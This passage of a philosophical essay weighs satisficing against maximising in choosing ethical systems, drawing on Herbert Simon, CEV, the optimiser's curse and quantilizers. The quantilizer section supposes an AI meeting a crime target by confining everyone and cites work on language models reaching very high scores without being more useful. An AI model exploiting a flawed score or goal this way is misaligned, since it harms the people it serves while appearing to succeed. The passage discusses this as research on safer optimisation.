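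Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the problem. Computer scientists have methods that are guaranteed to come close to the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences. But when the task is to choose the largest possible committee in which no two members are enemies, they have strong reasons to believe that no fast method can guarantee even a roughly good answer in every case. A pollster can compare a forecast with the election result, but nobody can observe what extrapolated humanity would choose. The error in an approximation of CEV could therefore be measured only by checking it against judgements that people already trust.

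Dearnaley accepts some extrapolation. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* he wants a "theory of errors" to explain when people's values mislead them, especially in conditions unlike those the values evolved in. A taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, but now it gives many of them diabetes. He also thinks an AI should consider both what people expect to think of an outcome and what they would think after living with it for a while, except where the experience would damage their judgement, as heroin does.

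Yudkowsky would call most corrections like these short-distance extrapolations, meaning conclusions that a person would readily accept once someone explained them. A society can test such a conclusion by explaining it and seeing whether people change their minds, or by trying a new rule in one town before adopting it everywhere. It has no comparable way to test a claim about what its members would want after a thousand years of perfect reflection.

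## Meeting the requirements well enough instead of maximising

A society without a usable ideal still needs a rule for choosing among the ethical systems it knows. Dearnaley advises it to satisfice. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed this idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to describe how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. He was thinking of chess players, house sellers and businesses, so a semi-realist has to show that the idea also suits the choice of an ethical system.

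### Simon's rule

When Simon was writing, economists usually assumed that a rational person knows all the options, can predict what each will lead to, and can rank all the outcomes. Simon found no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an option that leads only to satisfactory ones. A chess player can look for a good move this way without having to find the best one. Simon estimated that a game can continue in about 10²⁴ ways over the next eight moves by each player. When he tried his method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations.

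When an outcome matters in several respects that people cannot put on one scale, Simon's rule sets a minimum for each. Someone comparing jobs can insist on a certain salary and a bearable climate without working out how much money sunshine is worth. Simon applied the same rule to groups, with a separate minimum for each member. A semi-realist who wants an ethical system to be tolerable for every group makes a very similar demand.

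People who examine options one at a time take the first satisfactory one. If they find none, they can lower their standards or widen the search. Simon expected standards to rise where good options are easy to find and to fall where they are scarce. Adjusting standards this way is sensible for someone selling a house, but a society that had not yet found a way to farm without slaves could use the same reasoning to declare slavery acceptable. For hard requirements, widening the search is the safer response. Simon noticed people widening the search when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin. Many tried to invent safer options.

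Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, in a paper about an animal that must find food and meet other needs in an unpredictable environment. In a simplified version, the animal has a 10 per cent chance of finding food on any day. If it can go 40 days without eating, its chance of starving before it finds any is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If it can last 80 days, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. The animal can do very well without comparing two feeding places. In a passage of his autobiography quoted in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, Simon adds that under natural selection, survivors only need to be fitter than the competitors that lose. But people want more from an ethical system than survival, so the animal's success does not show how high their standards should be.

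### Three systems and four requirements

Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, traces his doubts about maximising to a study of playgrounds in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Officials from the school board and the public works department, which managed the playgrounds together, seemed to agree on the goals but quarrelled constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and supervision. One department saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance. According to economics textbooks, they should have adjusted the budget until an extra dollar did equal good in either use, but nobody could measure that.

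A designer of ethical systems has the same difficulty with safety, freedom and the other things people want. Suppose a society scores three systems from 0 to 10 on four requirements. In one of them, a caste system, hereditary servants do the hardest work and everyone else lives comfortably.

| | Safety from disaster | Life of the worst-off group | Average personal freedom | Mutual support | Passes? |
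|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | |
| Free system | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Close-knit system | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Caste system | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 | No |

A maximiser could add up the scores, after deciding how much weight to give each requirement.

| Weights | Free | Close-knit | Caste | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 26 | 26 | 27 | Caste |
| Freedom counts double | 35 | 30 | 34 | Free |
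| The worst-off group counts double | 32 | 33 | 29 | Close-knit |

Each system ranks first under some weights, and a small change in the weights can change which one does. If the life of the worst-off group counts 1.25 times instead of once, the close-knit system overtakes the caste system by 27.75 to 27.5. Scoring freedom out of 20 instead of 10 would have had the same effect as doubling its weight. With thresholds, the free and close-knit systems pass and the caste system fails whatever the weights are, because a high score on one requirement can't make up for a low score on another.

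The result depends on the thresholds. If the society raises the threshold for the worst-off group from 5 to 7, only the close-knit system passes. If it instead raises the threshold for freedom from 4 to 5, only the free system passes. If it does both, no system passes, and it has to look for a new one or lower one of the two thresholds. The case against the caste system is much more secure, since that system passes only if the society lowers the threshold for the worst-off group to 2.

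The designer has therefore replaced a dispute about weights with one about minimums, which may be easier to settle. People can discuss how badly off anyone should be allowed to be without deciding what freedom is worth. They may not even need to agree on a number, since members who would set the threshold for the worst-off group at 3 accept the same two systems as members who would set it at 6.

Under Simon's rule, the society would adopt the first system it examined that met the requirements. This favours the system it already has, and anyone who controls the order in which people consider the others. With only three candidates, the society can avoid this by examining all of them before it chooses.

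### What it costs to keep looking

The usual defence of satisficing is that search takes time and effort. Suppose for the moment that ethical systems do have a single measurable value, that this value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that assessing a system costs 0.02. A designer has already found one worth t. The next has a probability of 1 − t of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (1 − t)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − t)²/2. Another look is worth its cost only if this exceeds 0.02, and the two are equal when

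(1 − t)² = 0.04, so t = 0.8.

The designer should take the first system worth at least 0.8. One system in five is that good, so she will assess five on average, which subtracts 0.1 from her result. The one she accepts will be worth 0.9 on average, leaving her with 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5 she would assess only two on average but end up with 0.71, and with a threshold of 0.95 she would assess 20 and end up with 0.575. If she insisted on assessing 100 systems, the best would be worth about 0.99, but the assessments would subtract 2.

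Satisficing with the right threshold is thus the best policy in this case. Simon derived a similar result for a house seller, who should refuse any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting. But the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate that figure. Simon thought real sellers start with a high price, see what offers come in and adjust. The designer of an ethical system usually knows even less about what she has yet to find.

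The argument is weaker when more is at stake. According to *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), it is obvious for choosing a restaurant, slightly less so for choosing a university, and perhaps unpersuasive when a decision affects life and death. If the designer's choice matters a hundred times as much and assessing a system takes no more effort than before, that effort falls to 0.0002 relative to what is at stake. The best threshold rises to 0.98, and she should expect to assess 50 systems. An ethical system may govern millions of people for generations, so the effort of a few more studies is a poor reason to stop early.

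However, studies may not reveal much about an untried system. The kibbutzim needed decades to find out how parents would respond to children's houses, and the experiment was hard on families. When the only reliable way to assess a system is to live under it, trying another one risks more harm as the stakes rise. *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival* (Harter, 2014) reports a related warning from Simon's lectures that experts often advise organisations to use unrealistic or even impossible methods of optimisation, and that following such advice can threaten an organisation's survival.

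People can also save effort by simplifying everyday decisions instead of the choice of a whole system. *Ethical Design Patterns* compares ethical rules of thumb to the standard patterns that make large applications much easier to build than tangled code does. It argues that these rules make it easier to have predictably good effects on large human undertakings than calculating consequences directly does. In 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism for AI systems, in which an AI tries to act on the agreement that the affected people would reach under the right conditions. Because working out that agreement takes a lot of time and effort, the AI uses simpler methods where they are accurate enough, such as following an established rule. A semi-realist can borrow these methods but will doubt that there is always one agreement for them to approximate.

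### Errors in the measure

Maximisers also face the problem that their measure may be wrong. Suppose that the true values of 1,000 systems are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds lie between 40 and 60. Each assessment adds a normally distributed random error with the same standard deviation. The highest score will then be about 96 on average, but the system that earned it will have a true value of only about 73. On average, half of the top system's lead over the mean is luck, because the true values and the errors vary equally. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

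The curse is a reason to expect disappointment, but not yet to choose differently. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the top system remains the best choice. A designer who took the first system to score 80 or more could expect a true value of about 68, which is lower than the top system's expected value. She would have to assess only 59 systems on average, but that advantage belongs to the earlier argument about search effort.

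Even when errors are normally distributed, the highest score can be misleading if some assessments are much less accurate than others. Suppose that the standard deviation of the errors is 5 for familiar systems and 20 for untried ones. For a familiar system, four fifths of the difference between its score and 50 is likely to be real, so one that scores 70 has an expected value of 66. For an untried system, only one fifth is likely to be real, so one that scores 100 has an expected value of 60. The designer should therefore prefer the familiar system despite its lower score, but a maximiser can reach the same conclusion by discounting each score according to its reliability.

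Satisficing does better when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that most assessments have an error of about 5, but one in 100 is a blunder that gives a score of 120 regardless of quality. If 1,000 systems are assessed, some of the assessments will almost certainly be blunders, and those systems will have the highest scores. The top-scoring system then has an expected value of only 50, the same as a system chosen at random. A designer who took the first system to score at least 70 could expect about 65, even though about a fifth of the systems that pass would still owe their scores to blunders.

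In principle, someone who knew about the blunders could ignore any score near 120, so the argument for satisficing is strongest when nobody knows where the measure fails. For example, a government might judge its laws by how satisfied people say they are. This could be a good guide as long as nobody interferes with the answers. But a government that did everything it could to raise the figure might find that the easiest way was to punish anyone who complained. If it only had to reach an ordinary level, it would have less reason to look for such methods.

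### Choices that cannot be undone

Some errors are worse because nobody can correct them afterwards. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley extends his concern about extinction to any irreversible choice that people might later regret, and recommends keeping options open. He does not reject optimising altogether, but ranks survival before flourishing, which he calls priority-based optimisation. Once a society has reduced the risk of disaster to an acceptable level, it can try to make life as good as possible.

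A calculation shows why survival deserves so much weight. A society with a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year can expect to last about 1,000 years, and one with a risk of 0.2 per cent about 500. If the riskier society's ethical system made every year 10 per cent better, its expected total would be worth about 550 ordinary years, compared with 1,000 for the safer one. The riskier system would have to make life twice as good to match the safer one. But this is a maximiser's argument, and it does not show that survival should have absolute priority.

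If lower risk had absolute priority, a society would have to give up all its freedom even to reduce the yearly risk of extinction from 0.01 per cent to 0.0099 per cent. A limit on risk avoids this, because the society can turn to other goals once it is within the limit. The limit has to cover everything the society does, since many small risks add up. If each of a hundred projects carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, the chance that at least one causes it is about 9.5 per cent.

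Others doubt that people can achieve the most by making survival more likely. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill considers someone who thinks that humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that the future will then be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. If we take these figures as exact, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10 per cent, while making the future twice as good would raise it to 16 per cent. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that very good futures are probably a narrow target rather than one most surviving societies would hit. If so, a society that stops at "good enough" could miss most of what it might have achieved.

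This reasoning relies on a scale that runs from worthless to the best feasible future, and a semi-realist doubts that human values supply one. If they don't, the claim that a future is 10 per cent as good as it could be has no definite meaning. But people can recognise particular improvements, such as a cure for a painful disease, without that scale, and a society that ignored these improvements because it had already met its thresholds would be making a mistake.

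Keeping options open is good advice even for maximisers. Suppose that flooding a valley for a reservoir is equally likely to turn out 100 units better or 80 units worse than leaving it alone. The expected gain is 10 units, so a maximiser who had to decide today would flood it. If a study that would use up 5 units will show which is true, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 45, because the society can leave the valley alone if the study shows that flooding would be worse. Simon allowed for this by suggesting that people judge a choice partly by its immediate results and partly by the position it leaves them in for later choices.

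Constitutions can close options too. The United States Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. A society can still have good reasons to bind itself, since workers will not rely on a pension that the next parliament can cancel. A semi-realist would therefore consider how much harm a commitment could do if it proved mistaken and how soon people could escape from it.

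Satisficing is usually safer than it sounds because a society can raise its standards later. But Dearnaley warns in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* that in some scenarios people will get only about one chance to choose the goal of a powerful AI, or at least important aspects of that goal. A barely adequate choice would then be a serious risk, so the thresholds should be higher, and one requirement should be that people can still change the system.

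### Quantilizers

A satisficing rule does not specify which satisfactory option to take. This matters little to a person choosing from a short list of familiar systems, but a powerful AI could consider options that no person would think of. If its goal is to reduce crime by at least 90 per cent, it might lock everyone in their homes. This disastrous option would count as satisfactory only because the designers forgot to list freedom among the requirements.

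In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described the quantilizer, a method that limits this danger. It starts with a base distribution, a source of options that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans careful human advisers might propose. The AI scores these options, keeps the top fraction q, weighted by how likely each option was in the base distribution, and picks one at random. If q is 1, the AI imitates the advisers. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like a maximiser.

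No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For example, if the AI keeps the top tenth, each option in that tenth becomes ten times as likely and the rest become impossible. The expected harm therefore cannot exceed 1/q times the expected harm from following the advisers, even if nobody has thought of that kind of harm. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that looks excellent. The risk of choosing a disaster is at most one in 1,000 if the AI picks from the top tenth, and one in 100 if it picks from the top hundredth. An AI that looked for the very best plan might choose a disaster every time. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee for every possible kind of harm.

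The guarantee depends on how rarely the advisers propose dangerous plans. If they propose them one time in ten, picking from the top tenth guarantees nothing, because every plan in that tenth could be dangerous. Risks can also build up over a series of choices. If an AI picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a harmful plan that depends on a particular choice at every step can become up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the advisers. The AI will also almost never choose an excellent plan that the advisers would almost never propose.

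Ryan Carey tested quantilizing in 2019 on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game. In each task, the score did not fully match what the designer wanted. Quantilizing worked better than imitation or maximising. He also found that it gives the best guarantee if the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates performance, but not if the score underestimates it. In 2024 Simon Dima and colleagues described an algorithm closer to Herbert Simon's original idea. The agent receives target ranges for several measures and acts so that the expected result on each stays within its range, without maximising any of them.

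Other research shows that the form of the limit matters. When developers train a language model for a higher score, they often use a penalty to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the most common such penalty can fail if errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Some models can then get an extremely high score without being more useful than the original. A quantilizer avoids this failure because it limits how much more likely any single option can become.

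The method is hard to apply to whole ethical systems because the obvious base distribution is the systems people have lived under. Many of those included slavery, so a guarantee of at most ten times their average harm is not reassuring. A designer would have to apply the hard requirements first. The method suits smaller reforms better. If a hundred towns have tried different policing rules without disaster, a country takes less risk by picking one of the ten most successful than by adopting an untried rule that a model predicts will do even better.

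### Needlessly worse outcomes

Philosophers have debated satisficing mainly as a rule for individual acts. Michael Slote defended it in the 1980s with examples of people who do something good without doing the best they could. In one, a hotel manager finds that a poor family's car has broken down outside and offers them a free cabin. She gives them the first one that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a better one is available. Slote thought most people would consider her kind and would not blame her for not looking further.

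In 2006 Ben Bradley argued that satisficing, the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, allows people to prevent a better outcome for no reason. Suppose an engineer regards 100 litres of clean water a day as enough for each household in a town. The pipes already deliver 120, and he turns a valve to reduce it to 100 for no reason. Satisficing permits this because the result is still good enough. Bradley examined several versions of the view and concluded that they all have this problem. He thought this included the versions that excuse people only from personal sacrifices.

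Bradley's objection applies to semi-realism if a society may knowingly choose a worse system merely because it passes. The society can prevent this with a rule against adopting a system when it knows of another that is better in some respect, worse in none, and no harder to adopt. Suppose someone proposes adding a visiting service for old people to the free system, and this would raise the system's score for mutual support from 4 to 6 without lowering any other score. The society should accept the proposal even though the free system had already passed.

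This addition fits Simon's original idea. He considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to decide whether to accept $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. If several offers above the minimum arrive together, the seller takes the highest. The manager who doesn't check every cabin is like a seller who accepts $16,000 without waiting for more offers, but the engineer is like a seller who has both offers and takes the lower one.

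Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed a similar fix for individual morality. He sets the threshold by how much effort morality can demand, and requires people to do the best they can within that limit. The engineer then acts wrongly, because leaving the valve alone would take no effort. This version needs a way to rank outcomes, which semi-realists often lack. They can still condemn the engineer, since nobody gains from what he does, but they can't make the same objection to a society that chooses the free system over the close-knit one.

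Bradley challenged satisficers to show that their view solves some problem. He was mainly addressing those who think maximising asks too much of people. A semi-realist has a different problem. A society may have no complete ranking of ethical systems by which to maximise, and may not have examined most of the systems it could adopt.

### Where to put a threshold

A threshold can look arbitrary because it treats nearly identical cases differently. If the minimum for the worst-off group is 5, a system that scores 4.9 for that group and 10 everywhere else fails, while one that barely reaches every minimum passes. A maximiser will say that this ignores useful information.

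Simon suggested that a threshold can be a reasonable approximation when the benefit of having more of something rises steeply at first and then levels off. For example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 calories a day can save a person's life, while going from 3,000 to 4,000 may do more harm than good. A designer who sets the minimum near the point where the benefit levels off will lose little by ignoring differences above it. But not every requirement has such a point. Each reduction in the risk of disaster makes a society safer, and some people will always value a little more freedom.

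Behaviour can also help to set the minimum. People may put up with a modest tax but evade it in large numbers above a certain rate, and the rule then stops working. Where that happens, evidence can locate the threshold at least roughly. When a group is too weak to resist, as in the slave-holding society, the minimum remains a moral commitment, and so does the weight that a maximiser gives to the group.

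Designers can also report how far each threshold could move before the verdict changed, as with the caste system in the example. If a system fails by only a tenth of a point, they can treat the case as undecided and look for a small change that would let it pass.

### Whether satisficing is really maximising

We can accurately describe a satisficer as maximising a score of 1 for satisfactory options and 0 for the rest, but this does not help anyone choose. A more interesting version of the complaint starts from the example in which 0.8 was the best threshold. If the right threshold is the one that gives the best result after accounting for the effort of searching, satisficing is only an efficient way to maximise.

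Simon accepted part of this. He thought that if people keep adjusting their standards to experience, their choices might in the long run match those of someone who searched optimally. But he insisted that they could do this without having to estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that is already too complicated for them. A person who tried to optimise the search would also have to decide how much time to spend on that problem, and then how much time to spend making that decision.

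Simon also pointed out that maximisers have to simplify in practice. In work on factory inventories, he and his colleagues assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best production plan easy to calculate. The plan was optimal for the factory the formula described, but at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon thought it was reasonable to look for either an exact optimum in a simplified world or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and did not think either approach was better in general. A government that maximises average income takes the first approach and may leave out safety and the fate of the poorest. If it checks four rough requirements instead, it may miss improvements that a precise calculation would have found.

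A house seller's offers are all in dollars, so there is a best price even if he never finds it. But if the requirements don't rank the free and close-knit ethical systems against each other, a maximiser can't find out which to choose by searching longer. Someone who still wants to call the choice maximising has to supply the missing ranking.

### Complacency

The most serious practical worry about satisficing is that people who have met a standard will stop asking whether it is high enough. Those who do well under the present system have an interest in low thresholds, and often set them. In the 1850s, a committee of prosperous citizens might have concluded that their society met every reasonable requirement, even though women could not vote and children worked in factories.

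Simon's idea that standards rise with success offers some protection. As countries became richer, many raised the minimum working age and required more years of school. But people can get used to bad conditions as easily as to good ones, and a long war or depression may lower their standards. A semi-realist can let standards rise when conditions improve and keep the hard requirements fixed when conditions worsen.

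A society can also keep a system while continuing to examine it. It might review its thresholds every ten years, let the groups that fare worst under a system have the final say on whether it is tolerable, and allow individual towns to try changes that the country does not yet want. Maximisers can become complacent too, since someone who believes he has found the best system has even less reason to keep looking. A satisficer claims only that the present system is good enough, so she can welcome a better one without having to admit that she was wrong.
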